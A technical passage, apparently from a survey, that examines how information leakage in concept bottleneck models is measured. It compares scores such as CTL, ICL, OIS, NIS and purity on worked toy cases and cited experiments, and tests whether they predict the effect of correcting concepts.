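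Estimates can differ between logits and probabilities because the sigmoid changes the distances between values. Logits of 6 and 8 are 2 apart, but their probabilities are only 0.002 apart. Kraskov and colleagues found that their estimator, KSG, failed on a very skewed distribution but gave excellent results once they took logarithms of both variables. CTL should be less sensitive than ICL to such changes because it uses Ross's method, which measures distances along only one axis, whereas ICL uses KSG, which compares distances along two.

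The sigmoid also changes the entropies in ICL's denominator, so even a perfect estimator would give different ICL values for the same model's logits and probabilities.

This affects Parisini and colleagues' finding that leakage levelled off at a higher minimum in logit models than in soft models. They trained the two kinds of model separately, so the logit models may really have leaked more. One could check by converting the logit models' outputs to probabilities and recomputing the scores. Any part of the gap that disappears was an artefact of the measurement.

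Replacing each output with its rank among the test images would avoid the problem, since logits and probabilities have the same order. Kraskov and colleagues found that ranking still gave correct estimates as long as they added a little noise.

### Two classifiers and a difference

Makonnen and colleagues estimate conditional leakage by subtracting the log loss of the full classifier, which receives the true concepts and the outputs, from that of the concepts-only classifier. If the concepts-only loss is on average e₁ too high and the full loss e₂ too high, the expected estimate is

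I(y; ĉ | c) + e₁ − e₂.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) points out that subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference. If the first bound is too high by e₁ and the subtracted bound is too high by e₂, the leakage estimate is negative when e₂ exceeds the true leakage plus e₁.

The full classifier often has the harder learning problem because it has twice as many inputs. In the smallest experiments of Makonnen and colleagues, it had 400 inputs (200 true concepts and 200 outputs) and 350 training cases. The other 150 cases were split equally between validation and testing. If the log loss has a standard deviation of 1 bit across cases, its average over the 75 test cases has a standard error of 0.12 bits.

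Makonnen and colleagues compared XGBoost, random forest and neural network classifiers on their synthetic datasets, mostly with default settings. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A random forest averages many trees trained separately. The neural network had one hidden layer.

| Classifier | Trend as the true leakage fell | Negative estimates |
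|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Clear decline, with some fluctuation when there were many concepts and high noise | Rare |
| Neural network | Clear decline with low noise, more variable with high noise | Occasional |
| Random forest | Small estimates that often barely changed, especially with high noise and few cases | Frequent |

They recommend XGBoost and attribute the random forest's poor results to overfitting and inaccurate probabilities. They also say every negative estimate came from the smallest datasets, but they identify these as "d=500", and d is their symbol for the number of features, not cases.

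The comparison ranks the classifiers only by whether their estimates move in the expected direction. Rarely giving negative estimates is not evidence of accuracy either, since a concepts-only classifier with a large e₁ would also prevent them. The neural network was also at a disadvantage on small datasets because it trained for 20 epochs in batches of 64, or about 120 updates with 500 cases and 2,200 with 10,000. Some of its improvement with more data may therefore reflect longer training.

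Makonnen and colleagues suggest that estimates were higher with 50 concepts than with 200 because a smaller bottleneck increases the potential for leakage, but the estimator could also produce this pattern. Adding concepts gives both classifiers more inputs, and if this raises e₂ more than e₁, the estimate falls even when the true leakage doesn't.

XGBoost could also miss a distributed code like SPLIT KEY, where two outputs reveal an unannotated bit only in combination. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, choosing the one that most improves the prediction, and neither of these outputs improves it alone. The tree may still find the combination by chance when there are only two outputs, but this is less likely with 200, because the selection rule does little to favor the two that matter.

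### Calibration

Overconfidence can remove much of the measured leakage. Suppose the full classifier predicts a balanced yes/no label with 90% accuracy. If it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9, its average log loss is 0.47 bits. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.999, its accuracy is the same but its average log loss is 1.00 bits, because the loss on each mistake is almost 10 bits. If the true concepts are uninformative about the label, the leakage estimate falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

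Makonnen and colleagues use temperature scaling to correct this. In the example, dividing the logits by 3.1 would reduce the probability from 0.999 to 0.9 without changing any predictions. Both classifiers need this correction, because an overconfident concepts-only classifier raises the leakage estimate instead of lowering it.

A single constant cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident about some images and underconfident about others. Makonnen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a basic calibration method and that reliable estimates may need a better one. They also suggest combining the two classifiers so that the extra inputs never increase the estimated uncertainty. That would prevent negative estimates, but if it did so by replacing them with 0, it would bias the estimates upward, as clipping does in CTL.

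### Vector outputs

Concept embedding models pass on a vector for each concept, and estimates based on neighbours become less accurate as vectors have more dimensions. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly through a cube. A smaller cube that contains three of them spans 0.3% of each side in one dimension, 5.5% in two, and 70% in 16. A point's nearest neighbours in 16 dimensions are therefore not very close to it. If a code makes only a small change to one of the 16 numbers, the estimator will probably miss it.

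Subtracting a reference makes matters worse. Counting gives a fairly accurate value for I(cᵢ; y), because both variables are discrete. If the estimate for the vector is much too low, the difference can be negative, and clipping then turns real leakage into a score of 0. Parisini and colleagues therefore omit the reference for vector outputs and compare normalised information across concept embedding models. Without their references, CTL becomes

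I(ĉᵢ; y) / H(y)

and ICL becomes

I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)).

They conclude that concept embedding models leak information between concepts and show what they call alignment leakage, in addition to the label information that the design intentionally allows.

Without a reference, a score of 0 no longer represents a clean model. In the OR task, the label score is 0.38 for a perfect c₁ output, 1 for the contaminated output in COPY, and 0.19 for the output in BLUR. The BLUR output scores lowest because it contains less information about its own concept, not because it is cleaner. An output that detects its concept poorly could also score 0.38 if it contains enough leaked information.

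Estimation errors can differ between models even when their vectors have the same length. Multiplying one of a vector's 16 numbers by ten leaves the true information unchanged, but gives that number more influence over which points are neighbours. If the leaked information is in that number, the estimate will rise.

The shuffle described for clipping could restore a reference for comparison. Exchanging whole vectors between images with the same value of cᵢ preserves their length and distribution, so the original and shuffled versions are similarly difficult to estimate from. The difference between their estimates is a fairer measure of the surplus than the difference between the estimates for a vector and a bit. It could still be too low, because an estimator that misses the code in the original vectors will give the same estimate for both versions.

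One vector in each concept's pair, ĉᵢ⁺, can also be tested on its own. It is meant to represent "present", but the encoder computes it for every image, including images where the concept is absent. If ĉᵢ⁺ differs systematically between images with and without the concept, it reveals the concept's true value, whatever probability the model or a person assigns. The mutual information I(ĉᵢ⁺; cᵢ) measures this, and the natural reference is 0, the value when the "present" vector is the same in every image.

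### Limits of other estimators

Neural networks can estimate mutual information between long vectors. A common method trains a network to distinguish real pairs, such as an image's output and its label, from pairs made by shuffling. The better the network does this, the more information the two variables must share. Foresti and colleagues note that such estimators suit complex, high-dimensional data but have trouble when the true mutual information is large.

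McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any method that guarantees, with 99% confidence, a lower bound on mutual information for every possible distribution. With N samples, such a method cannot usually give a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats, because samples can easily miss rare events that greatly change the true value. An event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing among N samples.

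For 1,000 images, the limit is about 27 bits. Leakage about the label cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is 7.6 bits for 200 equally common bird species, so the theorem does not rule out a useful bound on this leakage. The theorem matters more for minimality, which concerns all the information an output contains about the image, because that information can exceed the label's entropy.

Newer estimators avoid some of the older problems but need more data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) argues that this is the wrong trade-off for high-dimensional data with few samples. Concept datasets are often high-dimensional and small. HAM10K, for example, has only 6,498 annotated images.

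Foresti and colleagues tested estimators based on neighbours, classifiers and generative models. Each type clearly outperformed the others in some settings. Neighbour-based estimators did well with few dimensions and small samples, but failed on raw high-dimensional data. Many earlier tests used Gaussian variables, whose mutual information depends only on their covariance, so estimating it is no harder than estimating correlations. Their new benchmark also pairs real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 so that the true mutual information is known in advance.

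A similar test would suit leakage scores. One could take a trained model's outputs, shuffle them within each concept to remove the surplus, and add a code carrying a known number of bits about the label. Repeating this with codes of different sizes, and with codes split across several outputs, would show how much leakage an estimator can detect at that model's sample size and vector length.

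## Whether the metrics agree with one another

Two scores can disagree because they measure different quantities or because one estimates its quantity badly. Every value for the four small cases is exact, so any disagreement in the table below comes from how the scores are defined. The "Clean" column is for a model that outputs exactly the true concepts.

| Score | Clean | COPY | SPLIT KEY | BACKGROUND | BLUR |
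|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| NIS | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CTL, averaged | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICL | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Conditional leakage (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional leakage ranks COPY and SPLIT KEY in the opposite order from the other four scores. More data or better probes would not change this, because conditional leakage measures only the information the outputs contain about the label beyond what the full set of true concepts provides.

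BLUR has no leakage, but missing information raises OIS and NIS above their clean values, and shared uncertainty raises ICL. Agreement among these three scores therefore does not establish leakage.

### Hard models as a zero point

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on hard models because these models should score zero. CTL and ICL met this standard, but OIS did not, and NIS was high on every dataset.

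In defence of OIS and NIS, they also respond to concept errors and true dependence between concepts, so a hard model can score above the minimum without leaking. The size of this effect can be calculated.

For k independent, balanced concepts with an error rate of e, concept errors alone produce an OIS of 2e/√k. The soft and logit models that Parisini and colleagues compared on TabularToy had concept accuracies of at least 99.3%. In a hard model with 99.3% accuracy, concept errors would produce an OIS of only 0.008, while random error in the probes can add about 0.07. Concept errors are therefore a poor explanation for a high OIS on this dataset.

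The defence that high scores reflect true dependence between concepts works better for NIS. On TabularToy, a perfect model would have an NIS of 0.60 when the correlation is 0.25, and 0.65 when it is 0.75. Parisini and colleagues rescaled NIS so that 0.5 became 0 and 1 stayed at 1, which turns these values into 0.19 and 0.31. But they also found high values for models trained on dSprites and 3dshapes with independent concepts, which true dependence cannot explain because a perfect model should score 0 there.

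The test also favours CTL and ICL, because clipping removes the negative differences that concept mistakes tend to produce. Still, OIS does little to help choose between models if hard models score about as high as leaky ones.

Alshami and colleagues provide an independent check on CTL. They tested three hard architectures on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with 89 annotated parts and 20 classes, and found almost no leakage in any of them. However, CTL cannot rise much for hard outputs on PartImageNet, as on CUB. For example, a bicycle seat appears in 1.7% of the training images. If a hard output is positive for it at the same rate and the classes are equally common, CTL for this concept can be at most 0.02.

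The hard models had lower task accuracy on PartImageNet than a predictor given the true concepts, which is better evidence that they leaked little there.

### Matched pairs and the reversal of NIS

Parisini and colleagues also selected three pairs of models with nearly identical concept and task accuracy. In each pair, only one model lost accuracy when the true concepts replaced its predicted concepts. The last column gives that loss as a fraction of test cases, relative to a predictor trained on the true concepts.

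| Dataset | Model with no loss | Model with a loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (correlation 0.25) | Soft, λ = 5 | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.301 |
| dSprites (independent concepts) | Logit, λ = 5 | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes (independent concepts) | Soft, λ = 0.1 | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 0.674 |

By the CTL and ICL leakage criterion, the model with the loss was leakier in every pair. OIS was too noisy to separate the models. NIS tended to rank them the opposite way, with lower values for the leakier models.

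The way NIS defines a niche could produce this reversal. In COPY, the copy of c₂ changes ĉ₁ by only 0.02. Suppose ĉ₁ is instead 0.7c₁ + 0.3c₂, which takes the values 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Concept accuracy is still 100%, and the ideal values of OIS, CTL and ICL are unchanged because ĉ₁ still reveals both concepts exactly. But the correlation between ĉ₁ and c₂ rises from 0.02 to 0.39, so ĉ₁ stays in the niche of c₂ over a wider range of thresholds, and NIS falls from 0.75 to 0.67. A leak that is easier for a label predictor to use can therefore get a better NIS.

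Giving less weight to the concept loss probably encourages such wide codes, which would fit the dSprites and 3dshapes pairs. The implementation is another possible cause. Parisini and colleagues used the original code with its default settings, and a classifier that receives zeros in place of masked outputs can give misleading AUCs.

The evidence against NIS is suggestive but narrow. It comes from three pairs of individual models, all selected by the team that proposed the competing scores. Evaluating the same model five times shows how noisy the scores are, but not whether the reversal would recur after retraining. Work from other teams (Alshami and colleagues, and *Measuring What Matters*) tested CTL but not OIS or NIS, so it does not resolve the dispute.

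### Why CTL and ICL tend to rise together

CTL and ICL usually agree in trained models. They rose together across the concepts in Moreau and colleagues' news experiment and ranked the four architectures in *Measuring What Matters* in the same order.

CTL and ICL should rise together when several outputs leak the same information about the label. Suppose two concepts and the label are independent, balanced yes/no variables, and each output encodes its own concept and the label. Each output then determines the label, so CTL is 1. The outputs also share the label's one bit, which is half of each output's two bits of entropy, so ICL is 0.5. Removing the label from the outputs would reduce both scores to 0.

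The CTL and ICL scores diverge when each output leaks different information. If the label consists of two independent bits, and each output carries one of them in addition to its own concept, CTL is 0.5 and ICL is 0. A high correlation between the scores therefore suggests that the outputs leak the same information, and is not two independent confirmations of leakage.

In the news experiment, poorly predicted concepts had higher CTL than the rest, possibly because joint training had replaced information about those concepts with information about the label.

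Concept errors don't have this effect in BLUR, where they reduce the label information in each output and CTL remains 0. OIS rises with concept errors in both cases, so it should agree with CTL in models like those of Moreau and colleagues but not in models whose errors come from poor images.

Another reason for caution about this result is that the "true" concepts in the news experiment are continuous scores that two other networks computed from the similarity between each concept's name and the article or photograph. The model may therefore have a large concept error even if its concept predictions fit the article.

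### Opposite trends within one model

Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in concept embedding models using both each concept's probability and the vector that the label predictor receives for it. When they increased λ and replaced predicted concepts with their true values more often during training, CTL and ICL computed from the probabilities fell, but each concept's vector became more informative about the other concepts.

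Parisini and colleagues conclude that, under stronger concept supervision, the leaked information moved into the vectors. Someone who scored only the probabilities would conclude instead that the supervision had reduced leakage. The vectors determine the label, so the vectors' scores are more relevant to how the model reaches its decisions.

Some of the increase could come from true dependence between concepts, because the vector scores don't subtract a reference. The vectors also became more informative about their own concepts. If two concepts agree on 80% of images, a vector that encodes the first perfectly also carries 0.28 bits of information about the second. Independent concepts are the fairer test because they rule out this explanation.

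### Four architectures on one synthetic task

*Measuring What Matters* compares the scores with a test of how much each model depends on information beyond its concept predictions. The models classify fictional robots from twelve concepts. The test rounds each concept output to "present" or "absent". This leaves the concept predictions unchanged, so a drop in accuracy indicates that the model had been using other information in the outputs. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points, for the robots that the procedure selected.

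| Architecture | CTL | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | −6.0 |

The two models with the highest CTL lost the most accuracy when their outputs were rounded, but of the other two, the one with the higher CTL lost less. The ordinary model's outputs contained measurable surplus information, yet rounding them did not change its accuracy. Its label predictor was a logistic regression trained on the true concepts, so it could not have learned a code hidden in the exact probabilities.

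The energy-based model, which normally bypasses its concepts, lost accuracy because replacing its outputs makes it switch to predicting the label from the concepts.

The CTL values come from a single training run per architecture, while the accuracy changes are averages over ten runs. The small difference between the concept embedding model and the probabilistic model is therefore not meaningful in either column.

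A second experiment shows that two probes of the same kind can disagree when they are trained on different data. The robots' feet came in ten types, each either pointy or flat, but the model's training set contained only six of them. The researchers tested whether the concept vectors revealed foot shape for the four unseen types. A logistic regression trained on robots with those four types was at least 99% accurate in each of four runs. One trained on the model's original training robots was between 30% and 90% accurate.

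The vectors contained the missing information, but a predictor trained only on familiar robots could not reliably use it. The label predictor had the same difficulty, with accuracy of 90% to 91% on familiar foot types and 71% to 83% on unseen ones. OIS trains its probes on part of the test data, so it resembles the first probe and can detect codes that the label predictor could not have learned in training.

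### Purity in a shared benchmark

Alshami and colleagues measured purity alongside CTL. For each true concept cᵢ and output ĉⱼ, they compute the variation of information, H(cᵢ | ĉⱼ) + H(ĉⱼ | cᵢ), which is the uncertainty that remains about each when the other is known, and convert it to an agreement score, 1/(1 + variation of information). Purity is the difference between a true concept's highest and second-highest agreement scores, averaged over concepts.

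In COPY, ĉ₂ has an agreement of 1 with c₂. The output ĉ₁ also determines c₂, but c₂ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about ĉ₁, so their agreement is 0.5 and the difference between the two agreements is 0.5. For c₁, the agreements are 0.5 and 0.33, so the difference is 0.17, and the average of the two differences is 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.67 for a clean model, 0.46 for BACKGROUND, 0.25 for SPLIT KEY and 0.11 for BLUR.

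Purity therefore behaves more like minimality than like any score in the first table. Irrelevant background colour lowers it, and it is lowest for BLUR, even though nothing has leaked there.

In the benchmark, hard models had higher purity and almost no CTL, while soft models had lower purity and more CTL. The form of the outputs could produce the purity difference, so this pattern may not show that the two metrics agree. When entropies are calculated from unrounded probabilities, nearly every image has a different output value. With 1,000 images and a balanced concept, every output then has an agreement of 0.10 with that concept, whether or not the output represents the concept, and purity is 0. Applying the same coarse bins to all models would reduce this effect.

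Purity also depends on how common the concepts are. Two independent concepts that each appear in 1.7% of images have an agreement of 0.80, so even a perfect model has a purity of 0.20 for them. Alshami and colleagues attribute the hard models' lower purity on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part to the datasets, and rare parts would be enough to cause such a drop. As with NIS, one should also compute the score for the true concepts before comparing datasets.

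Purity and CTL changed somewhat differently when the team raised the weight of the concept loss from 0.001 to 1. Purity improved slightly and was highest at a weight of 1 for every model. CTL fell steadily for the soft models on PartImageNet but hardly changed on CUB.

They also report that a third measure, deletion, follows the same pattern as purity and CTL. It removes concepts in order from most to least useful and averages the remaining accuracy. A low value means the model relies on a few concepts. On CUB, the hard models scored 0.07 to 0.09, the ordinary soft model 0.10 and the concept embedding model 0.47, which fits the pattern. On Pascal-Part, however, the ordinary soft model scored 0.111, lower than all three hard models (0.112 to 0.191). The hard models' very low values on PartImageNet are not informative, because their accuracy was only 10% before any concepts were removed.

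In one result, CTL seems to conflict with minimality. The soft models with higher CTL include the design of Almudévar and colleagues, whose training penalises departures from minimality. However, the benchmark version may not have trained properly, since its concept accuracy on CUB was 72%, compared with 95% to 96% for the other models.

### Compressing all the outputs together

Galliamov and colleagues train models with a penalty on I(ĉ; x), the total information the outputs contain about the image. They report substantially lower leakage and higher label accuracy in many models. On CUB, the penalty raised the label accuracy of a jointly trained soft model from 70.8% to about 72.7%, while concept accuracy stayed similar or rose slightly.

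This penalty targets something different from OIS and NIS, the leakage scores they cite. For all the outputs together, I(ĉ; x) is 2 bits in both a clean two-concept model and COPY, because ĉ₂ already contains the information that ĉ₁ duplicates. The exact penalty therefore does not discourage the copy, although OIS and NIS are highest in COPY. In BACKGROUND the total is 3 bits, so the penalty discourages storing the colour, which OIS and NIS do not measure.

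The total, I(ĉ; x), also includes legitimate information about the concepts, since I(ĉ; x) = I(ĉ; c) + I(ĉ; x | c). A model can therefore reduce the total by detecting concepts less well. On AwA2, concept accuracy in jointly trained hard models fell from 97.9% to 96.8% or 97.0%, depending on the version of the penalty. Reporting the two terms separately would show how much of the reduction came from surplus information.

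### Clean outputs from the wrong part of the image

None of these leakage and impurity scores measures where in the image a concept prediction comes from. If the outputs equal the true concepts on every test image, all the scores are at their clean values, even if the model infers the colour of a bird's wing from its head.

Alshami and colleagues tested this with attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a concept prediction. Their localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the annotated region. With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, the three hard models scored 0.14 to 0.16 on PartImageNet and 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part. The same models had almost no measured leakage and concept accuracies of 96% to 98%.

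High scores are harder to reach for small parts, because attribution spread evenly over the image would score only the part's share of the image area. In PartImageNet, that share averages 15% for a four-legged animal's head and 2% for its tail, counting only images that show the part.

Another test, which doesn't use attribution maps, takes models trained on CUB and gives them synthetic images of birds with one attribute replaced by another. The hard models recognised the new attribute only 31% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models memorise the typical attributes of each species. This memorisation produces correct concepts on ordinary photographs, so leakage scores would not reveal it.

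Localisation scores are no more consistent with one another than leakage scores are. One study ranked six models with each of three attribution methods. The rank correlation between pairs of methods averaged 0.62 on PartImageNet but only 0.16 on CUB and 0.10 on Pascal-Part.

They nevertheless add CTL, 1 minus the localisation score, and 1 minus purity to get a single measure of risk. All three terms lie between 0 and 1, but in practice they vary by very different amounts. On PartImageNet, localisation scores range from 0.11 to 0.17 across the six models, a difference of 0.06, while the 4-bit leak in the earlier PartImageNet example would add only 0.014 to the risk measure through CTL.

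## Whether the scores predict what happens when concepts are corrected

Nobody knows how much a trained model leaks, so comparing the scores with one another cannot show which is right. Researchers therefore compare them with an observable quantity, the change in label accuracy when true concepts replace the model's concept outputs. A label predictor that relied on leaked information should lose accuracy when a correction overwrites that information. A score that predicted this effect would also be useful in practice, even if it measured leakage imperfectly.

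### The intervention score

Parisini and colleagues summarise the effect of correction in an intervention score:

S_int = A_ref − A_corr

Here A_corr is the model's label accuracy after someone corrects every concept, and A_ref is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same design trained separately on the true concepts. Higher scores are worse. Subtracting A_corr from A_ref excludes errors that any predictor of that design would make, for instance because a linear predictor can't fit a label that depends nonlinearly on the concepts. The order of the corrections doesn't matter, because the score uses only the accuracy after all of them. Hard models score 0 by construction, since their label predictor is trained on true concepts.

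If each concept output is a single number that a correction sets to 0 or 1, then correcting every concept makes the label predictor's input independent of the encoder. The intervention score then tests only the label predictor, whereas CTL, ICL and OIS test only the encoder's outputs. The intervention score is still related to these metrics because training fits the encoder and the predictor to each other, but the small cases show that this relation can be weak. The values below are original to this reference.

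| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reference | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY, predictor uses only ĉ₁ | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0.25 |
| COPY, predictor rounds both outputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| SPLIT KEY | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| BLUR | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In COPY, a predictor can get every label right by thresholding ĉ₁ at 0.03. After correction, ĉ₁ is 0 whenever c₁ is absent, so this predictor misses the quarter of images that show only c₂. A predictor that rounds both outputs and applies OR does not miss them. Both rows use the same encoder and therefore have the same leakage scores, so none of the scores could predict which predictor would do worse after correction.

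In SPLIT KEY, correcting the concepts destroys the code for the unannotated bit u and halves the accuracy. The intervention score is still 0, because a predictor trained on the true concepts cannot recover u either. So when concepts are incomplete, the score does not count the accuracy a model loses when correction removes its leaked information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler test that would detect this loss. It measures accuracy with the model's own concepts and then with all the true ones, and treats a drop as a sign of leakage. But if the model makes many concept errors, the accuracy gained by fixing them can hide the loss.

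### Pairs of models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues provided the first evidence that impurity predicts the effect of correcting concepts. They trained a soft model and a logit model on dSprites with independent concepts. The two models had fairly similar concept and label accuracy, with the logit model slightly ahead. When concepts were corrected in random order, the soft model's accuracy rose, while the logit model's fell significantly. The logit model also had considerably higher impurity, as measured by both OIS and NIS.

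Probabilities and logits need different replacement values, which could explain the result. To control for this, the team trained two logit models with the same encoder design but different label predictors, one with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and the other with 8 and 4. The two models had similar concept accuracy. Correction helped the model with the larger predictor and harmed the one with the smaller predictor, which again had the higher OIS and NIS.

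This rules out the correction method as the only cause. However, a very small predictor might do poorly even when trained on the true concepts, and the experiment doesn't include that baseline. There are also only two comparisons, and NIS showed the opposite pattern in the three pairs that Parisini and colleagues later examined.

In those matched pairs, the TabularToy logit model's intervention score of 0.301 means that its accuracy fell from 99% to about 70% when it was given perfect concepts. The leakier 3dshapes model fell from 100% to about 33%. CTL and ICL identified the worse model in each pair, but the team had picked the pairs because their two models responded so differently to correction. The result therefore shows that the scores can separate extreme cases, but not how well they rank ordinary models.

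### Correlations over eight datasets

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on unselected models. For each dataset, they trained 60 to 90 soft and logit models, using six to nine values of λ, the weight of the concept loss, and five training runs per setting. They evaluated each leakage score five times per model, drew 10,000 samples from the resulting distributions, and pooled the correlations with the intervention score. In the table, an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

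| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, correlation 0.25 | 0.75* | 0.69* | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, correlation 0.75 | 0.54* | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83* | 0.68* | 0.70* |
| dSprites, dependent concepts | 0.67* | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent concepts | 0.84* | 0.86* | 0.82* |
| 3dshapes, dependent concepts | 0.79* | 0.69* | 0.70* |
| CUB | 0.72* | 0.67* | 0.44 |
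| HAM10K | 0.49* | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The correlation is significant for CTL on all eight datasets, for ICL on five and for OIS on three. CTL has a higher correlation than OIS on every dataset, but OIS has a slightly higher correlation than ICL on three, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform OIS on all eight.

The significance counts deserve less weight than the correlations. A correlation of 0.49 across 60 independent models would normally have a p-value below 0.001, but the table gives a p-value of 0.12 for OIS on TabularToy, which has that correlation. The pooling method evidently treats the data as much less informative than 60 independent models. Sampling from each score's distribution also lowers the correlation of a noisy score such as OIS. Averaging its five evaluations first would better show what OIS measures, though a single evaluation will still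 be noisy.

On each of the three synthetic datasets, all three scores are worse at predicting the effect of correcting concepts when the concepts depend on one another, as real concepts usually do. On HAM10K, the medical dataset, CTL has a correlation of 0.49 with the intervention score, so it accounts for only 24% of the variation in that score.

A larger problem is that λ affects both scores. A low λ lets the encoder store extra information and also lets the label predictor drift away from the true concepts, so the two scores would rise together even if CTL added nothing to what λ already indicates. A developer knows λ without computing any leakage score, so to be useful, CTL would need to predict the effect of correction among models with the same λ and the same form of output. These correlations do not show whether it does.

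Moreau and colleagues also found that correcting concepts reduced accuracy in a model that combines text and images, and took this as confirmation that leakage affects interventions. But they attributed the loss to leakage after observing it, which is weaker evidence than if a leakage score had predicted it.

A correlation is not enough to make CTL a pass/fail test, because someone must also choose a threshold. CTL depends on the number of classes and is an average over concepts, so a value that is safe on one dataset may not be safe on another. Finding the right threshold for a dataset would require correcting concepts on it, which would already give the developer the result that CTL was meant to predict. Full correction takes one pass through the label predictor, so Parisini and colleagues' objection that intervention tests require a lot of computation applies mainly to elaborate methods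 of choosing which concept to correct next. CTL adds detail about individual concepts that the intervention score cannot provide.

### Leaky models that respond well

Parisini and colleagues say poor intervention performance has perfect specificity but poor sensitivity as a sign of leakage. They mean that poor performance after concepts are corrected always indicates leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out.

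In a concept embedding model, each concept has two vectors, and a person corrects the concept by selecting one of them. If both vectors encode the label, the predictor gets the label right whichever one the person selects. Parisini and colleagues found that such models could have an intervention score near 0 despite severe leakage. The models' label accuracy rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and was unrelated to concept accuracy. Earlier work on CUB found that removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts left label accuracy essentially unchanged.

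Training can even make leakage improve the response to correction. Concept embedding models are usually trained with random interventions, which replace some predicted concept values with the true ones. The encoder can then lower the label loss by putting more label information into the vector that a correct intervention would select. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They measure it as the label information in the vectors a correction would select minus the label information in those it would reject. They found it on TabularToy and CUB, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K, and it was stronger with more concept supervision and more frequent interventions during training. Correcting a concept then raises accuracy partly by supplying this extra label information, though the gain looks like proper use of the concept.

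Supplying wrong values helps to distinguish these explanations, because it should reduce the accuracy of a predictor that uses the concept but not of one that gets the label from elsewhere. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests models with both correct and wrong values, and finds that wrong values harm concept embedding models less than they harm LDCBM, a model whose evidence for each concept is meant to be more concentrated. The paper calls this effect responsiveness, and warns against treating it as a direct measurement of leakage.

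The claim of perfect specificity is also too strong in principle. Suppose an output is always 0.2 when its concept is absent and 0.8 when it is present. The output contains exactly the information in the true concept, so nothing has leaked. But the label predictor was never trained on a 0 or a 1, and a nonlinear network could respond to them in any way. Most networks would probably handle this example well. A more realistic case is setting several logits to extreme percentiles at once, a combination that the predictor rarely received in training.

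### The case for benign leakage

If leaky models can respond well to correction, eliminating leakage may be the wrong goal. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is so when the concepts are incomplete, and proposes allowing leakage that meets the sufficiency and localisation conditions. The formal statement of these conditions splits each output into a part c̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residue Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged, with −i meaning all the concepts except i.

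- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The residues supply the label information that the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ). The changeable part contributes as much about the label as the true concept does.

Training can encourage sufficiency by also minimising the label loss after all concepts are set to their true values. With a flexible enough predictor, the lowest possible value of this loss is H(y | c, R), which equals H(y | c) − I(y; R | c). The first term depends only on the data, so the only way to lower the minimum is to store more label information in the residues. Localisation has no such simple loss. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

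The main test used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A hybrid model passed on 22 concept outputs and 500 activations with no assigned meaning. Corrections did not change these activations. The comparison model used independent training and had almost no leakage.

| | Hybrid with extra loss | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Five largest weights per species shared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

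The last figure for the independent model compares two training runs with different random seeds. The hybrid model also had higher accuracy throughout correction. Without the extra loss, a hybrid model shared only 2.01 of its five largest weights and hardly responded to correction. Both hybrid models have the same 500 activations, so the capacity to leak cannot explain why they responded differently. The extra loss taught the predictor to use the concepts.

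The similar weights are weaker evidence that the hybrid model makes predictions in the same way as the independent one. A weight's effect depends on the scale of the activation it multiplies, and the 500 extra activations have no fixed scale. The effects of many small weights can also add up to more than those of five large ones. The hybrid model classified an additional 26% of birds correctly, and nearly all of that gain must come from information that a user reading the 22 concepts cannot see.

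On AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, jointly trained soft models with the extra loss started out more accurate than independent models but lost accuracy as more concepts were corrected. The soft models have no residue, so each correction destroys some of the leaked information, as in SPLIT KEY.

This argument reverses the target for conditional leakage. Makonnen and colleagues proposed dividing conditional leakage by the maximum the image allows. The usual view is that this ratio should ideally be 0%, but sufficiency requires it to be close to 100%. A limit on conditional leakage would reject the hybrid model, while a limit on the CTL of its 22 concept outputs might accept it only because the leak is in the other 500 activations. Neither result would indicate how the model responds to correction. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that no property of the outputs alone can guarantee a good response,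 because the response also depends on the label predictor.

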